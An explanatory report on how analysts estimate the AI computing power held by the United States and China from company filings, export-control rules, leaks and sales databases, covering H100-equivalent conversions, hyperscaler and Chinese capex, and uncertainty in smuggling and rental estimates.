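# How much American and Chinese AI computing power can be seen from public records

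## What is being counted, and why the count is difficult

AI chips are processors that train and run artificial-intelligence models in data centers. The American company Nvidia sells more of them than anyone else, and its H100, on sale since late 2022, has become the standard against which other chips are compared. China's leading designer is Huawei, whose AI chips are called Ascend. Neither the United States nor China publishes the number of AI chips it has, so any national figure is an estimate, usually pieced together from company accounts, trade records, court cases and satellite images.

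*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress think tank, describes the three main ingredients of a finished AI chip: a logic die that does the arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it that supplies the data, and advanced packaging that joins the two. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has almost 90% of the world's capacity for leading-edge chips. Buyers install the chips in very large numbers. Amazon claims to have had a million of its own Trainium2 chips online at one Indiana campus by the end of 2025, as You, Somala and Edelman note in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (2025), the methods paper for a sales database run by the research group Epoch AI.

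### Why the number matters

A developer's computing power, or compute, limits how large a model it can train and how much work the finished model can do, so a shortage of chips restricts both. According to IFP, the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. IFP expects inference, or running trained models, to use up to two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026.

The US government treats Chinese access to compute as a security matter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, explains why in its 2026 rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The bureau worries that models trained on American chips could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022 for similar reasons, but without a count it is hard to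 tell how well the restrictions work. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a spring 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, makes this complaint throughout.

### Why nobody publishes a total

Most of the companies that know part of the total do not disclose it. Nvidia has disclosed the most. Its then chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a slide of sales through October 2025 that covered four million chips from the Hopper generation (the H100 and its relatives) and three million from the next one, Blackwell. The slide listed the Blackwells as six million because it counted the two dies inside each chip separately, as You and colleagues worked out. Both totals excluded China. AMD, Nvidia's American rival, combines its AI chips with other processors in its accounts, and Google does not disclose how many of its in-house chips it buys.

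Smugglers do not file accounts, and a sales total would not show who uses the chips anyway. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have made cloud companies identify their customers, but in spring 2026 ChinaTalk was still calling for it to be put into force.

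China's government announces a national figure for computing power, but in operations per second, which cannot be converted directly into a number of chips. American figures are also imprecise, despite the volume of paperwork. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind alone had computing power equivalent to about 1 million to 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products.

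### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in power that a plain count means little. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e):

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

"8-bit" refers to the short, low-precision numbers that AI models can work with. "Dense" means the chip performs every multiplication. Chipmakers often advertise a higher speed that assumes the chip can skip some multiplications by zero.

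The H20, for example, is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. It is rated at about 296 trillion operations per second, roughly 15% of the H100's 1,979 trillion. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1,495,000 H20s. Multiplying by 0.1496 converts that to about 224,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), so a headline could accurately use either figure to describe the same purchases.

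The conversion rates that ChinaTalk's figures imply for the main chips are these:

| Chip | H100e per chip | Description |
|---|---|---|
| A100, A800 | 0.32 | Nvidia's flagship of 2020, and its version for China |
| H100, H800, H200 | 1.0 | The H800 is the version for China; the H200 has more memory |
| H20 | 0.15 | Nvidia's later, slower chip for China |
| B200 | about 2.5 | Nvidia's Blackwell generation |
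| Ascend 910B | 0.34 | Huawei |
| Ascend 910C | 0.77 | Huawei, newer |

The unit measures only arithmetic, so it is a poor measure of the H20, which has slow arithmetic but fast memory. When a language model generates an answer, the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. ChinaTalk describes the H20 as arguably better than the H100 at this work. If one H20 only matched one H100 at running models, China's H20s would count for nearly seven times their H100e figure for that purpose, though they would still be poor chips for training.

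The H100e count also leaves out networking speed. A large training run spreads one calculation over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links slow down the whole cluster. The H800 has slower links than the H100 but still counts as a full H100e.

A chip may also fail to deliver its rated speed. Huawei's software and reliability are hard to judge from outside, and its ratings are partly guesswork. You and colleagues found no published 8-bit figure for the Ascend 910C and assumed it was about double the 16-bit one. Smuggled Nvidia chips may have the right rating but no access to Nvidia's repair service. The H100e is still the best common unit available, and it suits training better than inference, but a gap of 10 or 20% between two H100e totals is very weak evidence of which owner can do more.

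### Stock and yearly additions

Compute stock is everything a country or company holds on a given date. Additions are what it gained over a period, and press reports often confuse the two. You et al. estimate that Huawei's chips came to 180,000 H100e in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025. The second figure covers only what was added in 2025, so the stock at the end of that year was at least the sum of both, about 710,000 H100e, assuming all the chips still worked.

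The date of a count matters almost as much as the definition because the industry is growing so fast. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held steady, the latest year's chips would make up around 60% of all the compute ever sold. Even a careful estimate of the total stock in December 2025 is therefore badly out of date by November 2026.

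The number of chips sold also exceeds the number in use. You et al. count chips when the designer ships them, which can be months before a data center switches them on. They also do not subtract chips that have failed or been retired, although they expect chips to typically last three to six years.

A much bigger gap between sale and use opened in 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong that November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports to the mainland. Counted as one H100e each, they exceed ChinaTalk's estimate for all the foreign chips China had legally bought by the spring. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a count based on that law would include these chips, even though Chinese developers cannot use them yet.

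### Owner, host and user

A company in Singapore might buy a chip, install it in a data center in Malaysia, and rent it to an AI developer in Beijing. The owner is then Singaporean, the host country is Malaysia, and the user is Chinese. The chip might appear in Malaysian import records and in the Singapore company's accounts. It would not appear in Chinese customs records, even though the developer in Beijing can use it much as it would use a chip nearby.

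Suppose the Singapore company belongs to a Chinese group. An analyst who assigns chips by the owner's address still counts this one under Singapore, while one who goes by the ultimate parent counts it under China. Under its new rule, the bureau also goes by the ultimate parent when it checks who a data center's customers are.

American figures have the same three layers. IFP estimates that the United States hosts roughly 75% of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Comparisons between countries are misleading when they use a different layer for each country. For example, if an American cloud company rents chips in Malaysia to a Chinese customer, those chips are included in both a count of American-owned chips and a count of Chinese-used chips.

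### The export controls behind the Chinese count

US rules determine which chips could legally reach China in which months, and this lets analysts date much of the Chinese stock by model.

- **October 2022:** The United States restricts exports of the A100 and other chips above set limits on arithmetic speed and network bandwidth. Nvidia responds with the A800 and H800, which have slower links.
- **October 2023:** A revision catches the A800 and H800. Nvidia designs the H20, which ships from about February 2024.
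- **April 2025:** The H20 comes under a license requirement, and sales stop.
- **December 2025:** President Trump announces that the United States will permit sales of the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20.
- **January 2026:** A new rule provides for case-by-case licenses and caps China's volume of each product at half of what US customers have received. IFP estimated that this could allow up to one million chips.
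- **November 2026:** From the 19th, exporters need a license for chips bound for any data center that supplies significant compute to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need one, with an exception for American companies.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the November rule, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. Regulators calculate this measure by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. Data centers that were already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. Estimates of rented compute from before then may not hold afterwards.

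Chips that the United States has licensed for China may not reach a Chinese data center, as the H200s in Hong Kong show. On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, without explaining why. The effect of a ban on the total is also uncertain, because smuggling may replace some of the blocked chips. ChinaTalk argues that the loss of the H20 gave Chinese companies more reason to smuggle.

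### The sum

An estimate of what Chinese companies can use has four parts:

China's usable compute = legal imports + domestic chips + smuggled chips + chips rented abroad

The first three groups of chips are in China. Those in the fourth are elsewhere and usually belong to someone else, so the total measures use, and an estimate of chips inside China has to leave the fourth group out. This difference alone can explain a large disagreement between two published totals. ChinaTalk's total for all four groups was about 2.8 million H100e in spring 2026, with rented chips the largest and least certain part. ChinaTalk was most confident in the figure for legal imports because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue.

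### How analysts express their uncertainty

Most serious estimates come with a 90% interval, a range that the author thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The usual way to produce one is a Monte Carlo simulation. Suppose Nvidia earned $12 billion from H20s in a year and each chip sold for between $10,000 and $15,000. The number sold is then between 800,000 and 1.2 million. In practice the revenue and the mix of models are also uncertain, so a computer picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the answer, and repeats the process thousands of times. The median (middle) result becomes the headline figure, and the interval is the range left after removing the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of results.

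Estimates of hidden trade can have very wide intervals. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e for chips smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is much closer to the low end.

The estimate's reliability depends on the ranges that go into it, and analysts have to choose the ranges for smuggling partly by judgment. ChinaTalk ran its smuggling model 200,000 times and got a median of 240,000 H100e for 2025. Then news broke of an alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. ChinaTalk raised its lower bound on smuggling and reran the model, and the median rose to 312,000.

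## What American company filings reveal about both countries

Company accounts are the main source for counts of American chips and of the chips China obtained legally. An American company with publicly traded shares must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator. Executives who lie in these reports risk fines and prosecution, so the figures deserve more trust than those in a press release. But the reports are meant to inform investors about money, so anyone counting chips has to estimate the number from dollar figures.

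### What listed companies must report

Each report includes a cash flow statement, which shows capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and servers. Notes to the accounts cover leases and large purchase commitments, which are orders the company has promised to pay for later. Companies must also break down revenue by line of business (segment) and by country where the amounts are large enough. They must disclose when one customer brings in 10% or more of revenue, but they don't have to name the customer.

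Commitments to future spending give the earliest warning of a build-out. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of cloud companies' spending, cites figures from Alphabet, Google's parent company, showing $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026 and another $152 billion of leases not yet begun and other obligations. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) puts the total in Alphabet's filing at $1.08 trillion, stretching past 2031. That is more than five times Alphabet's planned capex for 2026, but it includes energy and other supplies, so nobody can work out from it how many chips Alphabet will buy.

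Executives also take analysts' questions on quarterly earnings calls, where they often forecast capital spending and describe which products are selling. Chip counts depend heavily on these remarks, although no rule requires executives to make them.

### What the hyperscalers spend

The largest data-center operators are called hyperscalers. In the United States, they are Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Fitzgerald puts the combined capital spending of the first four at over $210 billion for July to September 2026, up 84% from a year earlier.

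| Company | Capex, July–September 2026 | Capex planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $45 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |

The quarterly figure for Microsoft is Fitzgerald's total minus the other three companies' figures. Oracle is smaller, and its fiscal year ends in May. Epoch AI puts Oracle's capex at about $35 billion for the four quarters through November 2025, roughly triple the 2024 figure.

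The companies do not all define capex the same way. Meta's figure includes principal payments on finance leases, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Accountants treat these leases much like purchases. Fitzgerald also includes finance leases in Amazon's quarterly figure, but Amazon's own $220 billion forecast covers only cash spending. Differences of a few billion dollars between companies may therefore come from the accounting.

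### What the spending figures leave out

None of these figures includes a chip count. Alphabet came closest to providing one when it told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking, and 35% to data centers. Technical infrastructure was most but not all of its capital spending, so servers and networking cost at most $33 billion.

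Much of that sum evidently goes on things other than AI chips, such as ordinary servers, memory, cables and switches, so dividing it by the price of a chip would overstate the number of chips bought. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and You and colleagues estimate that it pays about $12,000 for the latest model in their data, the TPUv7. At that price, the sum would buy nearly 2.8 million chips in three months, but some analysts forecast only a little over 4 million for the whole of 2026.

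The share of capex that goes to chips also varies between companies. Amazon's capex pays for warehouses as well as data centers, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion total. Oracle leases its buildings and told investors that the "vast majority" of its capex buys equipment. A billion dollars of Oracle's capex therefore probably buys more chips than a billion of Amazon's.

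Some hardware never appears in its builder's capex. Google has begun selling TPU systems to other companies, and goods for sale count as inventory rather than capex. Meta owns 20% of data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the facilities once they are ready. Fitzgerald does not know whether even that 20% will appear in Meta's capex.

Company accounts also show little about where the chips are. Annual reports usually give separate dollar values for long-lived assets in the United States and abroad, but each figure combines land, buildings and servers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* page does not currently cover location. It assigns each chip to the company that controls it, regardless of where the chip is or who rents it.

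### Unlisted laboratories and SpaceX

An unlisted company files no public accounts. Even full accounts would show few chips at OpenAI or Anthropic, because they would report their rented computing power as an operating expense. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore estimates the compute each laboratory uses separately from the compute it owns. Epoch AI starts from the laboratories' own statements about electrical power where possible.

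Disclosures by listed suppliers can also show roughly how many chips an unlisted customer is buying. Broadcom, the American company that helps Google design TPUs and has them made, told investors that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion worth of TPUv7s in late 2025 and early 2026. Its chief executive also spoke of supplying Anthropic with one gigawatt of TPU compute in 2026. Epoch AI assumes about 1,700 watts for each chip and its share of the supporting equipment, so one gigawatt would power about 600,000 chips.

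A company that wants to go public has to publish a prospectus, which can contain much better data. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, disclosed in March 2025 that it had ended 2024 with 250,000 Nvidia AI chips (graphics processors, or GPUs) and 360 megawatts of power. A year earlier it had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts. It added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts in 2024, or 1,472 watts for each new GPU.

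The following year, CoreWeave published its power capacity every quarter but no chip counts. Epoch AI converted the megawatts into GPUs, using this ratio for Hopper chips and higher estimated ratios for the newer Blackwells. After adding chips that CoreWeave had probably bought but not yet installed, it estimated a total of 852,000 H100e for the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 811,000 to 866,000. As a check, it multiplied the working chips by typical rental prices, which implied revenue of about $4.9 billion for 2025. CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

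Epoch AI also relied more on data centers than on accounts for xAI, the developer of the Grok models. It estimates that xAI had about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, based on the capacity of the company's two large sites near Memphis. Outside investors own part of one site, but Epoch AI counts all of it as xAI's for simplicity. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, but its accounts would not settle the number. The segment rules can require a listed group to report the revenue and profit of a large AI business separately from its rockets and satellites, but they do not require it to report how many chips it has.

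### From revenue to chips

Most chip counts for the big companies start with the sellers' revenue. You and colleagues estimate Nvidia's sales in four steps:

1. They take Nvidia's revenue from data-center computing hardware for a quarter, after removing 1 to 5% for software and cloud services.
2. They divide it among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives said about sales.
3. They divide each model's revenue by an estimated price, which gives the number of chips.
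4. They convert the chips into H100e.

The database puts A100 sales in early 2022 at about $1.77 billion, which at $12,000 each makes 147,645 chips. Each A100 has 0.315 times the computing power of an H100, so the total is 46,554 H100e. The entry is labeled as the first quarter but leaves out January, because Nvidia's fiscal quarter began at the end of that month.

The main source of uncertainty is the price per chip. Reports put a standalone A100 at about $10,000, but Nvidia's 2020 list price for a complete server worked out at $25,000 per chip. You et al. used a range of $10,000 to $15,000. The same revenue would buy 177,000 chips at the lower price or 118,000 at the higher one, so price alone accounts for most of the published 90% interval of 113,423 to 191,482 chips. In computing power, the interval runs from 35,763 to 60,376 H100e, or from 23% below the central estimate to 30% above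 it. The central estimate of 147,645 chips is therefore better read as roughly 150,000.

Nvidia's own sales slide provides a check on the method. It lists 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells, while the model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

The match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it seems, because You and colleagues chose their prices partly to fit the slide. In January 2026 they found a bug that had inflated the prices for 2024 and 2025. Fixing it alone would have pushed their estimate of Hopper sales above Nvidia's figure, so they also raised their price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. The 15% shortfall for Blackwell is probably a better guide to the model's accuracy.

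#### Google and Amazon

Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, so Broadcom's accounts are the starting point for estimating Google's purchases. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2024 fiscal year, of which custom chips made up 65 to 70%, or roughly $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta accounted for up to $987 million of the custom chip total, a figure that is public only because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board, which obliges the companies to disclose their dealings. That leaves about $7 billion to $7.5 billion from Google.

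You et al. estimate the price of a TPU by adding up the cost of its parts and then allowing for Broadcom's profit. A TPUv7 costs Broadcom around $5,000 to make. If Broadcom keeps 60% of the sale price, Google pays $5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or about $12,500.

Estimates of the computing power held by Google, the world's largest owner of AI chips, depend heavily on the assumed mix of TPU models. In January 2026, You and colleagues revised their assumptions about Broadcom's margins and about when Google had switched from each TPU to the next. These revisions alone raised their estimate of the number of TPUs by about 5% and their estimate of total computing power by 36%.

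Amazon makes its Trainium chips for its own data centers, so there is no sales revenue from which to estimate how many it has. Satellite images and Amazon's statements point to about 1.3 million Trainium2s at two campuses built for Anthropic. You et al. judge that these are perhaps half of the total, and use a range of 2 to 3 million for the end of 2025. This method is looser than the one used for Nvidia.

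### From chips to owners

Nvidia's breakdown doesn't name the customers who bought its chips, but for most of 2025 the company said that large cloud companies brought in about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI takes "large cloud companies" to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, but not Meta, which has no cloud business.

Epoch AI relies on Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia for the split among companies. They estimate that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2024, Meta for 11%, and Amazon and Google for 8% each. Meta's share has some outside support, since the company said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year. That would have been about 12.5% of the total, but Meta never confirmed buying them.

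Capex provides another check, at least for Microsoft and Meta, which mostly buy Nvidia chips. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, the portion of its capex spent on Nvidia chips would have fallen. That seems unlikely in a year when AI was driving the growth in spending, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13%. It kept Microsoft at 21% and estimated about 9% each for Amazon and Google and 7 to 8% for Oracle. These adjustments are sensible, but they are judgments that no filing confirms.

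Big buyers also get discounts, so their share of the chips is larger than their share of the revenue. If hyperscalers have a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, then:

chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

If hyperscalers buy half of all chips at a 10% discount, the average price across the market is 95% of the full price, while hyperscalers pay 90%. They therefore get about 1.06 times as many chips per dollar as the market average (0.95 ÷ 0.90). Epoch AI multiplies the hyperscalers' chip counts by between 1.03 and 1.06 to allow for the discount.

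Timing adds a smaller error. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, so a chip can count as Microsoft's while it is still in that company's factory. Counts from data centers, by contrast, miss chips that have arrived but are not yet running. The estimate for xAI relies mostly on these counts, so it probably understates xAI's holdings a little compared with Microsoft's.

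### The results for the end of 2025

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), the five American hyperscalers owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone had the equivalent of around 5 million H100 chips, a quarter of the world total. Its TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of these, with an estimated range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total, less than any of the four biggest hyperscalers, though this excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

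These shares imply a world total of about 20 million H100e, the same figure that ChinaTalk takes from Epoch AI. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a lower total from the first release of the data. Nvidia's accounts then ran only to October, and the TPU estimate was revised upward three weeks later. Some of the apparent growth between the two totals therefore came from better data rather than new chips.

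The 70% figure includes chips that hyperscalers keep in other countries and excludes American owners such as CoreWeave and xAI, so it does not measure the American share of the world's compute. Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute belongs to companies that Epoch AI does not list individually. Many are smaller cloud providers. Others are part of what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects in which governments outside the United States support building capacity in their own countries. Epoch AI estimates that these projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, and says that companies rather than states seem to own most of them.

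Two companies' intervals can overlap even when it is fairly certain which company has more chips. Much of the uncertainty is about how many chips Nvidia sold in total, and an error in that total would move every buyer's figure in the same direction. Microsoft's lead over Meta in Nvidia chips, for example, could be quite secure even if their intervals overlapped.

### Legal sales to China

The same accounts cover American chips sold legally to China, the best-measured part of its stock. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data to list them by model in spring 2026:

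| Chip | Seller | Chips sold to China | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | Nvidia | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | Nvidia | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| MI250X | AMD | 3,000 | 600 |
| MI308X | AMD | 32,500 | 21,500 |
| Total | | about 1,966,000 | about 463,000 |

The H20 makes up three-quarters of the chips but slightly less than half of the computing power. ChinaTalk's 90% interval for the total is 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. The top of that range is about 1.4 times the bottom, compared with seven times in ChinaTalk's range for smuggled chips.

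The most reliable estimates are for chips whose sales the seller disclosed separately. AMD reported $390 million of MI308X sales to China in 2025, and Epoch AI divided this by an estimated price of $12,000 to get the 32,500 chips in the table. A price of $10,000 would give 39,000 chips and a price of $15,000 would give 26,000, but either would change China's total only slightly.

The H20 matters much more, and the evidence for it is good. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth in spring 2025, which is 354,000 to 460,000 chips at the $10,000 to $13,000 each that You and colleagues assume for that year. Analysts quoted by Reuters had put the 2024 total at about 1 million, which brings the combined total fairly close to ChinaTalk's 1,495,000. After the ban, Nvidia sold about $500 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China, perhaps 3% of the total, which Epoch AI treats as negligible.

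The A800 and H800 are harder to count. Nvidia does not seem to have published their sales, so You and colleagues inferred them from China's share of data-center revenue, which was 19% while the chips were legal. The A100 is even harder to count, because Nvidia sold the same model worldwide. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese customers bought between 10 and 20% of A100s before the controls of October 2022, and this range is the main reason ChinaTalk's interval is wide. Epoch AI's sales data begin in 2022, but the A100 went on sale in 2020, so the table may be missing some early purchases.

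ChinaTalk left out the H200 because orders were still waiting for approval. Grunewald (2026) estimated on November 11, in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China since the United States allowed sales in December 2025. If each counts as one H100e, they would bring the legal total to roughly 500,000. If Nvidia has also recorded sales of the roughly 600,000 H200s held up in Hong Kong, its revenue will greatly overstate how much compute has reached the mainland.

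### Why billing location is a poor guide

Nvidia's accounts also break down revenue by country, based on where its immediate customers are located. These customers are often server makers or distributors that pass the chips on, so the breakdown doesn't directly show how much China buys. In the year to January 2026, around 20% of Nvidia's revenue came from companies with headquarters in Taiwan. Epoch AI presumes that much of this was from Foxconn, which assembles servers for other companies. Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-center revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Most of the chips listed under Taiwan are therefore running elsewhere, including in Virginia and Texas.

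Nvidia too has to estimate who its end customers are. Its annual report describes revenue from indirect customers as "an estimation based upon multiple factors", including purchase orders and product specifications. The estimate should be reliable when Foxconn builds servers for Microsoft, since neither company has a reason to hide it, but it is less reliable when a buyer lies about where the chips are going.

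Even an accurate invoice may reveal little about who uses a chip. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers, according to Grunewald. The billing address was in Singapore, but Megaspeed rented the servers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia.

Smuggled chips create a related problem because they can be counted twice. Nvidia sold them, so its revenue and the world total of 20 million H100e already include them, usually under the name of a server assembler or a small Asian cloud company. An analyst who adds them to China's stock needs to subtract them from another owner's.

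## What Chinese company filings and leaks reveal

Chinese companies' accounts cover their purchases from Nvidia, as well as spending that American sellers' records would miss, such as purchases of Huawei chips. But few of the companies that matter publish accounts. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which all run large cloud businesses, report every quarter. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is one of China's largest buyers of AI chips, and the AI laboratory DeepSeek publish almost nothing about their spending, so outsiders depend mostly on leaks.

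### Who has to publish accounts

A Chinese company generally has to publish full accounts only if its shares or bonds trade publicly. The results announcements from Alibaba (2026) and Baidu (2026) carry both American and Hong Kong stock codes, so the two companies answer to regulators in both places. Tencent is listed in Hong Kong. All three post their results in English on the Hong Kong exchange's website, where anyone can read them for free.

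Reporting rules are looser for Chinese companies than for American ones. Foreign companies listed in New York must file an annual report but not detailed quarterly ones, and Hong Kong's main market requires accounts only twice a year. The three companies publish quarterly figures anyway. These are unaudited, although Tencent notes in its *Announcement of the Results* (2026), which covers the first half of the year, that its auditor has reviewed its figures, a lighter check than an audit.

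Two of the newer Chinese developers of language models, Zhipu and MiniMax, have also published accounts, in the prospectuses they had to issue before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu reported research spending of about 1.6 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, of which roughly 70%, or about $155 million, went on computing services. At $2 an hour for an H100, that would pay for around 18,000 of them running nonstop for six months, but at $3 an hour, only 12,000. An outsider also has to guess which chips Zhipu rented. Chinese chip designers issue prospectuses as well, but those are more useful for estimating production.

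An unlisted company files only basic information with China's company registry, such as its shareholders and registered capital. It doesn't have to tell the public what it spends on servers.

### What the listed companies spend

From July to September 2026, the three listed companies reported capital spending of about 139 billion yuan, or $21 billion.

| Company | Capex, billion yuan | Capex, billion dollars |
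|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 81.4 | 12.1 |
| Alibaba | 50.5 | 7.5 |
| Baidu | 7.3 | 1.1 |
| Total | 139.2 | 20.8 |

Tencent's figure comes from its own filing, 腾讯控股's *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026). Alibaba's comes from 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026), an item on the financial site Eastmoney that gives the amount in yuan and dollars. Baidu's comes from 凤凰网财经's *千亿市值互联网巨头，股价跌回五年前* (2026), an article about the company's falling share price. The table converts all three figures at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

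Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the same three months, by Fitzgerald's count. That is ten times as much.

A single quarter can give a false impression of the trend. Tencent's spending was up 527% from a year earlier, but spending in that earlier quarter was unusually low, at 13 billion yuan. The latest figure is about 3.5 times the quarterly average for the first half of 2025, which was about 23 billion yuan. Alibaba's spending rose 60% from a year earlier but fell about 25% from the 67.8 billion yuan of April to June, according to the journalist 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Alibaba mentions uneven purchasing cycles. It also attributes part of the year's increase to higher component prices and to buying more ordinary processors for AI agents, so its stock of AI chips probably grew more slowly than its spending.

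#### Differences in definition

Tencent's capex covers computers, parts, software and data centers, but also land, office campuses and intellectual property other than media content. Like the American companies, Tencent does not list AI chips separately. It recorded the 81.4 billion yuan as investment in the quarter but paid out 65.1 billion yuan for capex, so an analyst who compares one company's recorded spending with another's cash payments can be off by about 25%.

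Both of Tencent's figures leave out its advance payments for computing power. Tencent's free cash flow, the cash left after paying for operations and investments, was minus 69.1 billion yuan in the third quarter. Without the advance payments it would have been plus 16.9 billion, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026). The advance payments therefore came to about 86 billion yuan, more than all of Tencent's capex.

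Tencent counts these payments under operating cash flow. Companies normally put advance payments for equipment they will own under investing cash flow, so much of the money may be for compute that Tencent will rent. This is uncertain, because Tencent's managers discussed the payments together with capital spending on their earnings call. Adding all 86 billion yuan to the table would bring the Chinese total to about $34 billion, or a sixth of the American total. That would probably overstate a single quarter's spending, because Tencent says it has signed long-term contracts and expects the advance payments to fall.

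Alibaba's total, like the American ones, includes data centers abroad. A dollar also buys different amounts of computing power in the two countries. The best Nvidia chips cost more in China, where they are scarce and mostly illegal to import, but Alibaba designs some of its own chips and should get those more cheaply.

#### What executives tell investors

The most informative remarks about chip supply come from earnings calls. 第一财经's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that advanced compute is now less available to every Chinese company, whether it rents abroad or builds its own. Lau expected Tencent's next model to take longer as a result, but said Chinese chips were enough for running finished models. Executives seldom volunteer that a product will be late, so the admission deserves some weight, though a chip shortage is also a convenient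 excuse for a delay with other causes.

Spending plans are less reliable than records of past spending. Alibaba had promised to spend more than 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Its total capex in the six months to September 2026 was 118 billion yuan. At that pace, it would spend 380 billion in about nineteen months. But on a call in November, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that changes in compute policy around the world might lead Alibaba to lower its long-term targets. He still expected investment to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, so an analyst could use the call to support either a high or a low projection of China's stock of computing power for 2028.

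### ByteDance's leaked budgets

The public learns about ByteDance's spending from journalists who cite unnamed sources. In January 2025 Reuters reported that the company had set aside more than 150 billion yuan, then about $20 billion, for capital spending that year, with about half meant for use abroad. The Financial Times reported a plan to spend $12 billion on AI infrastructure in the same year. The two reports don't necessarily conflict, since the first figure covers all capital spending and the second covers only AI.

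In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance had spent around 150 billion yuan that year and planned to spend 160 billion in 2026, including 85 billion on AI processors. The 2025 figure almost exactly matches the January budget. This is encouraging, but both figures came from people inside or close to the company, and the December source may have been repeating the budget. There are no published accounts to check either figure against.

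A little over half of the leaked budget goes to chips, a breakdown that the listed companies' accounts don't include. If 160 billion yuan were spread evenly over the year, it would add about $6 billion a quarter to the Chinese total, bringing it to about an eighth of the American total.

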